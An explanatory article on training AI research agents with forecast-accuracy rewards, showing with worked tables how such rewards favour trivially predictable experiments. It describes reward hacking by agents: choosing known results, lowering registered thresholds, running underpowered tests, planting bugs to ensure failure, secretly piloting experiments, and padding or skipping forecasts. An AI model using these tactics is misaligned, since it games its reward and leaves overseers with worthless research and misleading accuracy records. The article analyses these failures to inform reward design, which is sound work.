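# Gaming forecast-accuracy rewards by choosing trivially predictable experiments

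## Research agents that forecast their own experiments

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them or has them run, and reports the results. Many current agents are large language models with access to code and computing power, and many of their experiments are in machine learning, where a test can be a short program. One way to train such an agent is to make it predict each result in advance and reward it for accuracy. If the agent also picks the experiments, it can easily earn that reward by proposing ones whose results everyone already knows. For example, it could keep confirming that a model trained on legal text gets better at legal text. Nobody would learn anything from these experiments, even though the forecasts would be accurate and could all be honest.

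Forecasting skill is still useful because an agent that can predict which experiments will succeed wastes less money on those that won't. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a study from Amazon and four universities, tested how well language models predict the effect of changing a training or inference recipe. It used more than 2,600 records of real experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. In multi-round research with a fixed budget for selecting experiments, predictors with that knowledge increased the best gain found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. But rewarding agents for accurate forecasts can lead them to choose experiments whose results are trivially predictable.

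### The reward loop

One turn of the training loop has six steps.

1. The agent proposes an experiment, say removing near-duplicate documents from a model's training data.
2. It registers an event, which is a yes-or-no statement about the result that it cannot change later. "Accuracy rises by at least 1 point" would do.
3. It states a probability for that event. This is its forecast, written q. Here q is 0.8.
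4. The experiment runs. Accuracy rises by 1.4 points, so the event has occurred and the outcome is 1. A rise of 0.6 points would have made the outcome 0.
5. A program compares the forecast with the outcome and computes a score.
6. Reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, adjusts the agent so that whatever it did on high-scoring turns becomes more likely.

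"Whatever it did" includes both the reasoning that led to 0.8 and the decision to propose this experiment rather than another.

The second step borrows from the older practice of preregistration, in which scientists file their hypotheses and analysis plans before they collect data. Social and behavioural scientists adopted it after a replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for bringing the practice to machine learning, so that readers can tell a planned test from a result that someone found by trying many analyses. A registered event is a much smaller commitment than a full plan. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well agents judge their own proposals, uses the same form as the example above, a statistic and a threshold that it must pass.

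Asking for a probability is better than asking for a plain prediction, though less simple, because some predictions are much safer than others. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), a machine-learning paper that logged its predictions in version control before reporting the outcomes, lists 28 scored predictions, of which 19 came true. The paper presents this tally only as a record, not a success rate, because some criteria were stricter than others. Probabilities handle this difference better, since a lax threshold should get a higher probability than a strict one.

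### Why such a reward appeals

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes common training pipelines in which the reward comes from executing the agent's solution, for instance from how well its program performs. This rewards improvements, so an agent that carefully tests a promising idea and finds that it fails may get no reward, even though the finding is useful.

Another option is to let a language model grade the research, but Kanke cites work by Ho and colleagues in which models that judged the soundness of research proposals leaned strongly towards approval. Human taste is also an inconsistent standard. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) cite a long record of disagreement among scientists and conclude that automated proxies for human interest are unreliable.

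A forecast reward needs no judge of the paper. It also pays the same for positive and negative results: an agent that gives an event 10% and sees it fail earns exactly as much as one that gives an event 90% and sees it happen. And a machine can do the checking, because all it needs is the registered statistic, the threshold and the measured number. (A machine can confirm that the number passed the threshold. Whether the experiment's code measured the right thing is a separate matter, and a harder one.)

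### Systems that already register predictions

Several research systems already carry out the first steps of the loop. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research goal through to a finished manuscript. Each candidate hypothesis must have an observable prediction and a falsification condition, a result that would count against it. The system records both before running small pilot experiments, compares them with the execution records afterwards, and runs full-scale tests only on the best-supported group of hypotheses. In one run, each pilot used just ten news items. The system keeps negative results in the record, and its instructions forbid treating a finding as weak merely because it contradicts the hypothesis.

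*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a research loop for simulated four-legged robots that learn to navigate. The loop's central record is an experiment card, which pairs each prediction with its outcome in a fixed format. Nobody can edit the card later, so a failed hypothesis cannot be relabeled as a successful one.

Other systems require numerical forecasts. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had an agent design algorithms for finding patterns in DNA and predict a range for its score before writing any code. Across the versions of the system that kept this step, the real score fell within the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most versions missed mainly on the low side. The forecasts never improved over a run. Dropping the step did not measurably harm the algorithms.

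In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) attach a probability to every hypothesis, in a log that allows additions but no deletions. Only evidence that passes a validation check can change the probability. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above, or refuted at 0.2 or below.

In these last two systems, as in EviGraph, the prediction guides the search or helps keep an accurate record, and no training reward depends on whether it is correct. AutoDiscovery does base a reward on the model's beliefs, but it rewards surprise rather than accuracy. It asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without and then with the experimental results, and rewards the search when the average answer crosses from one side of 50% to the other. Smith considered grading the agent's predictions but expected little from it, reasoning that prediction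 quality would become a second target for the agent to optimise, with no guaranteed link to the quality of its work.

### Scoring a probability

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace the mathematics of scoring forecasts to the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted to encourage truthful forecasts and compare forecasters. The best-known score from that period is the Brier loss, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the agent forecasts a probability of 0.8, the loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Training maximises rewards, so it is convenient to subtract the loss from 1, which gives Brier rewards of 0.96 and 0.36.

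The logarithmic score, written as a loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. If an event with a forecast of 0.99 fails to occur, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.61. If the forecast was 1, the Brier loss is at its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic loss is infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, treats this maximum as a critical advantage when the score is used as a training reward. The worked examples from here on use the Brier score.

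Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For the Brier loss a line of algebra shows why this holds. Write p for the probability that the agent actually holds, its belief. With probability p the event occurs and the loss is (1 − q)²; otherwise the loss is q². The expected loss is therefore

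p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when the forecast equals the belief and positive otherwise. An agent that believes 0.8 expects a loss of 0.16 if it forecasts 0.8, 0.17 if it forecasts 0.9 and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Forecasting below 0.8 also raises the expected loss.

Some plausible scores don't work like this. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same agent would expect to lose 0.32 by saying 0.8 and only 0.20 by saying 1, so it would learn in training to overstate its confidence.

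The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, split the expected Brier score in the same way and drop this term when they work out what an agent will report, which is valid when the question is already fixed. But the term depends on the experiment and shrinks as the result becomes more certain, so an agent that chooses its own experiments has a reason to make it smaller.

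### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being accurate. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events that the forecaster gives 70% happen. Suppose that 100 experiments each have one registered event, and 50 of these events occur. A forecaster that says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier loss is 0.25, which is the loss for saying 0.5 whatever the outcome. A second forecaster says 0.9 for half of the experiments, where 45 of the 50 events occur, and 0.1 for the rest, where 5 occur. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is 0.09 because it can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

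Lovén and colleagues use a stricter definition of calibration, which requires each stated probability to match the true probability of its own case. The forecaster who always says 0.5 does not meet this definition, despite meeting the looser one.

Suppose a third forecaster gets 100 easy experiments, in which 99 events occur, and says 0.9 every time. It is miscalibrated, because it forecasts 90% and the events occur 99% of the time. Yet its average loss is 0.018, a fifth of the skilled second forecaster's loss on harder experiments. A low loss can come from a good forecaster or from easy questions, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

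### What a proper score leaves free

The agent controls both the forecast and the thing it forecasts. A proper scoring rule disciplines only the forecast.

A small version of the problem shows up in ordinary question answering. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes RLCR, a training method developed by Damani and colleagues, in which a model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the confidence. Without the reward for correctness, the model could write nonsense, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score every time. RLCR prevents this by rewarding correct answers, but that requires an answer key, and nobody has one for which experiments are worth running.

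Lovén and colleagues describe a similar pattern in agents that must report their confidence before they act. Such an agent can stay calibrated and keep its freedom to act by passing over the most useful action for a safer one that it knows it can complete, but this makes its work worse.

An agent that games its forecasts by choosing predictable experiments can be hard to distinguish from a competent one. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiments, every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. They suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them. The agent was not rewarded for accuracy. Under an accuracy reward, the second explanation becomes more worrying because weak tests would help the agent earn reward.

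### Five example experiments

A fixed menu of experiments makes it easier to compare possible remedies on equal terms. The numbers in this one are invented for illustration.

| Experiment | What it tests | Belief p | Outside prior r | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | Whether fine-tuning a model on a domain lowers its loss there | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Which of two random seeds gives the higher score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
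| Informed question | Whether a data filter helps, when the agent has reasons to expect it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Secret pilot | A minor question that the agent has already run without reporting it | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Open question | Whether an important effect exists, when nobody can call it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The belief p is the probability the agent assigns to the registered event. We assume in the examples that p is correct, so an event with p = 0.8 has an 80% chance of occurring. The outside prior r is the probability an informed outsider would assign to the event before the experiment runs. The worth V is the value of running the experiment, regardless of anyone's forecast, and here it is either 1 or 0.

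The agent and the outsider agree on three of the experiments. The known result is a typical trivially predictable experiment, meaning that an informed outsider could forecast its registered event with near certainty. The coin toss is as unpredictable as an experiment can be, but it is just as worthless, because a random seed only sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run and no one needs to know which of two seeds did better.

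The agent and the outsider disagree about the other two. The outsider, who knows only the proposal, forecasts 0.5 for both. On the informed question, the agent's forecast differs because it has done some thinking that the outsider has not, which a laboratory would like to encourage. On the secret pilot, the agent's forecast differs because it has already seen the answer.

A good reward would rank the informed question and the open question above the other three. The open question is hard to rank that high because the best honest forecast for it is 0.6, only slightly more confident than the forecast for the coin toss.

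## Why an accuracy reward favours obvious experiments

An agent that forecasts honestly still expects to lose p(1 − p) on the Brier score. This loss is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The agent can reduce this loss only by learning more about the experiment or by choosing a more predictable one, and the second usually takes much less effort.

An honest agent receives the following scores on the five example experiments. Higher is better for the Brier reward, 1 − p(1 − p), and lower is better for the logarithmic loss.

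| Experiment | Belief p | Expected Brier reward | Expected logarithmic loss | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Informed question | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Secret pilot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1 |

The experiments rank in the same order under both scores, and the top two are worthless. The open question scores barely higher than the coin toss. In every row the agent's forecast matches what it believes, so checking its forecasts for honesty would reveal no problem.

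The differences are also large compared with the rewards for forecasting well. Suppose a careless agent gives the known result a probability of 0.52 when the true chance is 0.99. Its expected reward is 0.77, while the best possible forecast of the open question earns 0.76. So an agent can forecast an obvious experiment badly and still earn more than one that forecasts an important experiment as well as possible.

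### Why another proper score would not help

The incentive is not specific to the Brier score. With a Brier reward, for example, a forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. Its expected reward is the average of those two numbers weighted by the event's true probability p, so plotting it against p gives a straight line. Each forecast has its own line. The line for 0.5 is flat at 0.75, and the line for 0.8 is below it at p = 0.5 and above it at p = 0.8.

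Under a proper scoring rule, an honest agent's expected score always lies on the highest line at its belief. Following the highest line at each belief gives a convex curve, which bends upwards like a bowl. A convex curve between 0 and 1 always reaches its maximum at one of the two ends, where the experiment's result is certain.

Apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of a truthful forecast is a strictly convex function of the belief. Leonard Savage published this result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery prove a more general version. Witkowski and colleagues note that any strictly convex function yields a strictly proper rule. A designer therefore has infinitely many rules to choose from, and under all of them an honest forecaster expects a higher score from certainty in at least one direction (that an event will happen, or that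 it won't) than from any doubtful event.

The words "at least one direction" allow for asymmetric rules. Gneiting and Raftery mention Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately. A designer could build a rule whose lowest expected reward is at p = 0.2, which would reward a sure success more than a sure failure. But the agent would then just learn to register events that are sure to occur.

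The only way to make the curve flat, so that every experiment earns the same reward on average, is to give a fixed reward regardless of the forecast or the outcome. But then the agent would have no reason to forecast well. Any solution therefore has to use something besides the forecast and the outcome, such as an outsider's opinion of the experiment.

A cruder score favours obvious experiments even more. If the agent scored 1 for putting more than half its probability on what happened and 0 otherwise, it would average 0.99 on the known result and only 0.6 on the open question.

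The same convexity also makes forecasting rewards useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis on reasoning under constraints, describes how the bowl shape gives new information its value. Before thinking about the informed question, an agent might hold the outsider's belief of 0.5 and expect a reward of 0.75. If careful study would move its belief to either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely, its expected reward rises to 0.84. The study is worth 0.09 to the agent, and a laboratory would gladly pay for it. But swapping the question for the known result is worth 0.24 and requires no study. A flatter curve would shrink both gains.

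### When the agent chooses the questions

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise one has to separate the forecaster's performance from the "intrinsic predictability" of the events being forecast, which for weather varies by place and season.

A standard way to separate them is a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. It splits the average Brier loss over many forecasts into three terms:

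Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events occurred, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time has the maximum resolution, and the error shows up only in the reliability term.

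The table shows the decomposition for three forecasters. Two are from the earlier comparison, the skilled one with hard experiments and a careless one who said 0.9 for every easy experiment. The third is an honest forecaster with 100 obvious experiments, half almost sure to succeed and half almost sure to fail. This forecaster says 0.99 for the first half and 0.01 for the second, which matches their success rates.

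| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, hard experiments | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Careless, easy experiments | 0.008 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Honest, obvious successes and failures | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The careless forecaster beats the skilled one entirely because of the uncertainty term. In weather forecasting, the climate at a given location sets this term, but a research agent can lower it by proposing experiments with more predictable outcomes.

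*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) offers a simple test that would identify the careless forecaster. The uncertainty term equals the loss from forecasting the overall frequency every time, and a useful forecaster should beat that benchmark. The careless forecaster fails, with a loss of 0.018 against a benchmark of 0.010, while the skilled forecaster easily beats a benchmark of 0.25.

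But the honest forecaster in the last row passes the same test with a nearly perfect result. It mixes obvious successes with obvious failures, which keeps the uncertainty term at its maximum, so the ease of the experiments shows up as resolution and looks like exceptional forecasting skill. Skill scores, which compare a forecast with a benchmark, therefore need a better benchmark than the overall frequency.

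A two-part version of the decomposition makes the agent's control easier to see. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes the Brier loss as reliability plus the average variance of the outcomes once the forecast is known. If an agent reports correct beliefs, reliability is zero in the long run, so its loss is the average of p(1 − p) over the experiments it chose. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part decomposition to every strictly proper score, so a designer can't avoid this by switching to another one.

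### Rewarding calibration alone

Since the trouble lies outside the reliability term, a designer might reward calibration and ignore the rest. In expectation, this removes the incentive. An agent whose beliefs are correct is perfectly calibrated on known results and perfectly calibrated on coin tosses, so it gains nothing by preferring one to the other. (It gains nothing by preferring worthwhile experiments either.)

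In practice, however, a training program has to estimate calibration from a limited number of forecasts, usually with the binned calibration error. The program sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, calculates the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Chance alone produces gaps, and they are bigger when the outcomes are uncertain.

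An agent that forecasts 0.5 for each of ten fair coin tosses is perfectly calibrated, but exactly five events occur only a quarter of the time, and the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency averages about 0.12. If it instead makes ten forecasts of 0.99 about known results, all ten events occur 90% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.01, and the average gap is about 0.02. The average is about 0.10 for ten experiments like the informed question and about 0.12 for ten like the open question. With a hundred forecasts, the average gap shrinks to 0.04 for coin tosses and 0.007 for known results, so a longer record weakens the incentive to choose obvious experiments without quite removing it.

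The problem is worse when a short record is spread over many bins. If a bin holds a single forecast p, a calibrated agent's expected gap is 2p(1 − p), which is twice its expected Brier loss. A calibration reward then favours obvious experiments just as an accuracy reward does.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect in simulation. They built a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence levels followed those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions, and computed the binned error with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the binned error was systematically large, although the model's true calibration error was zero. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so the best-calibrated agents can be the most unfairly penalised.

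Either of two better estimators should remove much of the advantage of obvious experiments. Roelofs and colleagues recommend one that estimates the gap due to chance in each bin and subtracts it. *V-ECE* (2026) uses some of the data to learn a correction to the forecasts and the rest to test whether the correction helps.

Unlike proper scores, a calibration reward can also reward dishonest forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examined the existing calibration measures for forecasts made one after another and found all of them far from truthful. In some simple cases, a forecaster could avoid any penalty by misreporting but would receive a substantial one for forecasting honestly.

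An agent can use obvious experiments to make its past forecasts look better calibrated. Suppose it gave heads a probability of 0.5 on each of ten coin tosses and seven came up heads, leaving a gap of 0.2 between forecast and frequency. It then proposes four experiments that are sure to fail and forecasts a 0.5 chance of success for each. Now seven of the fourteen events it forecast at 0.5 have occurred, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster doing this with events whose outcomes it knows.

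They also prove that for sequential forecasts no calibration measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though measures can come very close. One of their constructions adds a small amount of squared loss, which is the Brier loss. If an agent picks its own experiments, this term again gives it a small reward for choosing predictable ones, though the term's weight shrinks as the record grows.

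### How training acts on the incentive

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards obvious experiments as long as the model sometimes proposes them. The model doesn't need a strategy or any understanding of how its score works.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes one training step. The model makes a group of separate attempts at each prompt in a batch, and each attempt gets a reward. The program then calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the others in its group, in the simplest case by subtracting the group's average. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

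Suppose the prompt asks the agent to propose an experiment and forecast its result, and five attempts each propose a different one of the five example experiments. Their average expected reward is 0.866. The last column of the table comes from a simplified model of training. The agent starts with a 20% chance of choosing each experiment. Each of 100 updates multiplies each experiment's chance by e raised to a tenth of its expected reward, then rescales the chances to add up to 100%.

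| Experiment | Expected reward | Advantage | Chance after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99 | +0.12 | 41% |
| Coin toss | 0.75 | −0.12 | 4% |
| Informed question | 0.84 | −0.03 | 9% |
| Secret pilot | 0.99 | +0.12 | 41% |
| Open question | 0.76 | −0.11 | 4% |

The two worthwhile experiments start with a combined 40% chance of being chosen. That chance falls to 13% after 100 updates and 3% after 200. The invented step size affects how fast it falls, but not whether it falls.

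These are averages, and single results vary. A forecast of 0.6 on the open question earns 0.84 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. In 99 cases out of 100, the known result earns almost exactly 1, which is more than the open question earns either way. In the remaining case it earns 0.02. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes their size but not their sign.

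Training makes the agent choose worthwhile experiments less often, even though the reward doesn't measure worth. Soubki and colleagues show that when training changes how often a model produces each output, the average level of any fixed trait of the outputs changes by a covariance, so the trait becomes more common if the outputs that show it tend to gain probability. Evolutionary biologists call this formula the Price equation. In the example menu, the two worthwhile experiments earn 0.80 on average and the three worthless ones earn 0.91, so the average worth of the chosen experiments falls. Real experiments probably follow the same pattern, since people seldom learn much from a result that everyone can predict.

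Soubki and colleagues first tested the formula on a small artificial agent with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait, training could not create it. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, yet the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training, and the formula closely accounted for the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

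Training favours predictability more strongly than the traits in those experiments, because predictability raises the reward directly, whereas those traits only occurred alongside something that did. Training could not reinforce obvious proposals if a model never made any, but current models propose experiments of varying difficulty, and even a slightly more predictable one has an advantage over the others in its group.

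The pressure to choose obvious experiments disappears if the prompt fixes the experiment. Suppose every attempt must forecast the open question, and five attempts give it probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their expected rewards are 0.72, 0.75, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.72. All five include the same unavoidable loss of 0.24, which cancels when the program subtracts the average reward of 0.74. The correct forecast of 0.6 then has an advantage of +0.02 and the two worst forecasts have −0.02, so training rewards only better forecasting. When the agent could choose the experiment, the known result earned an advantage about six times as large, which suggests how easily the choice of experiment can outweigh differences in forecasting accuracy. The prompt must also fix the registered event, because an agent that can set the threshold can make even an open question predictable.

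## Ways an agent can make an outcome predictable

An agent can make its results more predictable by choosing different questions. It can also keep the same question and change the registered event, the quality of the test, or which forecasts count towards its score.

### Choosing the question

The simplest method is to repeat an experiment that others have already done and predict the result they found. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists avoiding hard questions as one way research agents might reward hack, which means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend.

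Replications can be hard to predict even when the original result is known. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. A forecaster who gave every replication a 0.36 chance of significance would have averaged a loss of 0.23, almost as high as for coin tosses. An agent looking for easy reward would have to repeat findings that have already held up many times.

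The agent could also test something that is true by construction, so that its forecast has an expected loss of zero. For example, accuracy always rises if the experimenter first discards some of the questions that the model got wrong. Such cases can be hard to spot when the result follows from a definition. *Is psychological science progressing?* raises the concern that many findings in psychology are "pseudo-empirical", meaning researchers treat them as discoveries although they follow from what the words mean. A hypothetical example is a study finding that people who worry a lot score high on an anxiety questionnaire that asks how much they worry.

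### Moving the threshold

An agent can keep a worthwhile experiment and change only the event it registers. Suppose its forecast for the measured rise in accuracy from a new method is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points. It could then register any of these events for the same experiment.

| Registered event | Probability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
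| Rise of at least −3 points | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Rise of at least 0 points | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Rise of at least 2 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rise of at least 8 points | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 1.5 points, the forecast is as hard as the one for the open question. Lowering the threshold to −3 points raises the expected reward from 0.76 to 0.994. The lower threshold may not look suspicious, because engineers often want to know that a method won't reduce accuracy by more than 3 points.

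Deadlines work the same way. *Can you cheat the Brier score?*, a blog post, discusses a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. A rival site could get better scores from equally skilled forecasters by asking about 2020 instead. An agent can also combine results. If each of ten benchmarks has an independent 50% chance of improving, the event "at least one improves" has a probability of 0.999. (Real benchmarks tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower.)

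An easy threshold does less harm than a pointless experiment because the laboratory still gets a useful measurement. But the laboratory learns little from the forecast, since an agent that gives a probability of 0.994 to "at least −3" has barely indicated whether it expects the method to help.

### Running a weak test

Many registered events are defined as a statistically significant difference, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. The power of a test is its probability of finding a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. With too few runs, noise makes the test's power low, so the agent can safely forecast that the result won't be significant.

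The table shows the expected loss on the event "the difference is significant". In the last column, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the effect exists, and the test has a 5% false positive rate.

| Power | Loss if the effect surely exists | Loss if the effect has a 50% chance of existing |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

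The test with 6% power scores better than the one with 80% power, which would need roughly 90 times as many runs. An agent that is sure of the effect could also make the result predictable by raising the power to 99%, but that takes more than twice as many runs as 80%. If the agent doubts that the effect exists, extra power doesn't help, because the result of a stronger test depends more on whether the effect exists and is therefore harder for the agent to predict.

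Real experiments can easily have power this low. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examined whether memory helps agents in a simple grid-world game. Detecting a 5-point difference in the share of training runs that learned the task, with 80% power, would require 369 runs, each with a different random seed. By the usual approximation, five runs would detect that difference only about 6% of the time. The final success rate was much easier to measure reliably, so an agent could weaken this test just by measuring whether each run learned the task instead.

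An underpowered test is poor evidence of bad intent. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds found no significant difference between a new method and its competitors. In a simulation that assumed the competitors' worst-case errors were 1.5 times the new method's, the test had a power of 0.33. With fifteen seeds, the simulated power rose to 0.84, and the actual test favoured the new method over every competitor. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language-processing research. This was before anyone trained agents on forecast rewards.

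### Expecting failure

Most research ideas fail, so an agent that forecasts failure will usually be right. *DeepScientist* (2025) describes an AI research system that generated over 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 of them and made progress with 21. Forecasting a 2% chance of success for every test would have given an average loss of 0.02. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), about one idea in ten succeeded, so a 10% forecast for every idea would have given an average loss of 0.09. Human ideas often fail too. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) cites reports from large technology companies that 10–20% of their ideas succeed.

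These systems and companies were trying to succeed, so an agent that wanted predictable failures could make failure even more predictable by choosing worse ideas. When DeepScientist tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of its three tasks, instead of the ideas its system had selected, the success rate was effectively zero.

Buggy code can also make "no improvement" an almost certain result without testing the idea. Human experts examined 300 of DeepScientist's failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped early because of implementation errors. An agent could introduce a bug deliberately, much as some models answer test questions wrongly on purpose.

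Experiments can be worth running even when few of them succeed. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent spend two days looking for better ways to train a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Forecasting a 3% chance of success for every experiment would have given an average squared error of 0.03. An agent that proposed 700 hopeless changes could have forecast 0% every time with no error, so it would have earned slightly more reward for accuracy while finding no improvements.

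### Running the experiment first

An agent can run an experiment in secret, register an event it knows will occur, and then "predict" it. In the example menu, the secret pilot raises the agent's belief that the event will occur from 0.5 to 0.99, and its expected reward from 0.75 to 0.99. Reusing the random seed makes the second run more predictable because the program draws the same random numbers. Some doubt may remain, since exact repetition is often impractical on graphics chips, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes.

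Secretly running an experiment before forecasting its result works on important questions too. Doing this for the open question would raise the agent's expected reward from 0.76 to 0.99, and the laboratory would still learn the answer, though it would have to run the experiment twice. But if computing time is limited, the agent gains most by piloting experiments that need little of it, and many of those will be minor.

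Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, calls this practice PARKing, short for preregistering after the results are known. A related trick is "overissuing", in which researchers register many nearly identical experiments and report only the successful ones. Suppose an agent registers five versions of an experiment, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and forecasts 0.99 for all of them. At least one succeeds 97% of the time. If the reward program counts only the experiments the agent reports, it almost always gets a nearly perfect score.

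Yamada thought well-funded laboratories could do this most easily, because it requires paying for data and then discarding it. Experiments on language models have made it much cheaper. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes an estimate by Horton and colleagues that such an experiment can take "$1 and 30 seconds". It also reports a simulation with 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so an agent that secretly searched through them could register an effect in either direction and then confirm it.

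*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that once preregistration becomes a goal in itself, scientists will inevitably register results they already know, and that the fraud will be easy to hide. An accuracy reward gives an agent a similar goal, although a laboratory can monitor its agent's computing far more closely than a journal can monitor a scientist.

### Padding and skipping

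If the reward depends on the average loss, an agent can increase its reward by adding easy forecasts. Ten real forecasts at p = 0.7 have an expected average loss of 0.21. Adding forty forecasts at 0.99 lowers the average to 0.05, although the agent forecasts the ten real experiments no better than before.

An agent can also skip hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that forecasters who want a low average Brier loss should skip any question on which their expected loss is higher than their current average. If the current average is a(1 − a), with a no greater than 0.5, an honest forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is higher than the average whenever p lies between a and 1 − a. Such a forecast is expected to raise the average even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly.

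Padding makes this rule stricter. Before padding, the agent's average loss is 0.21 and a is 0.3, so the informed question, with p = 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.16, would lower its average. After padding, a is about 0.05, so the agent should skip every question with a probability between 5% and 95%, including the informed one.

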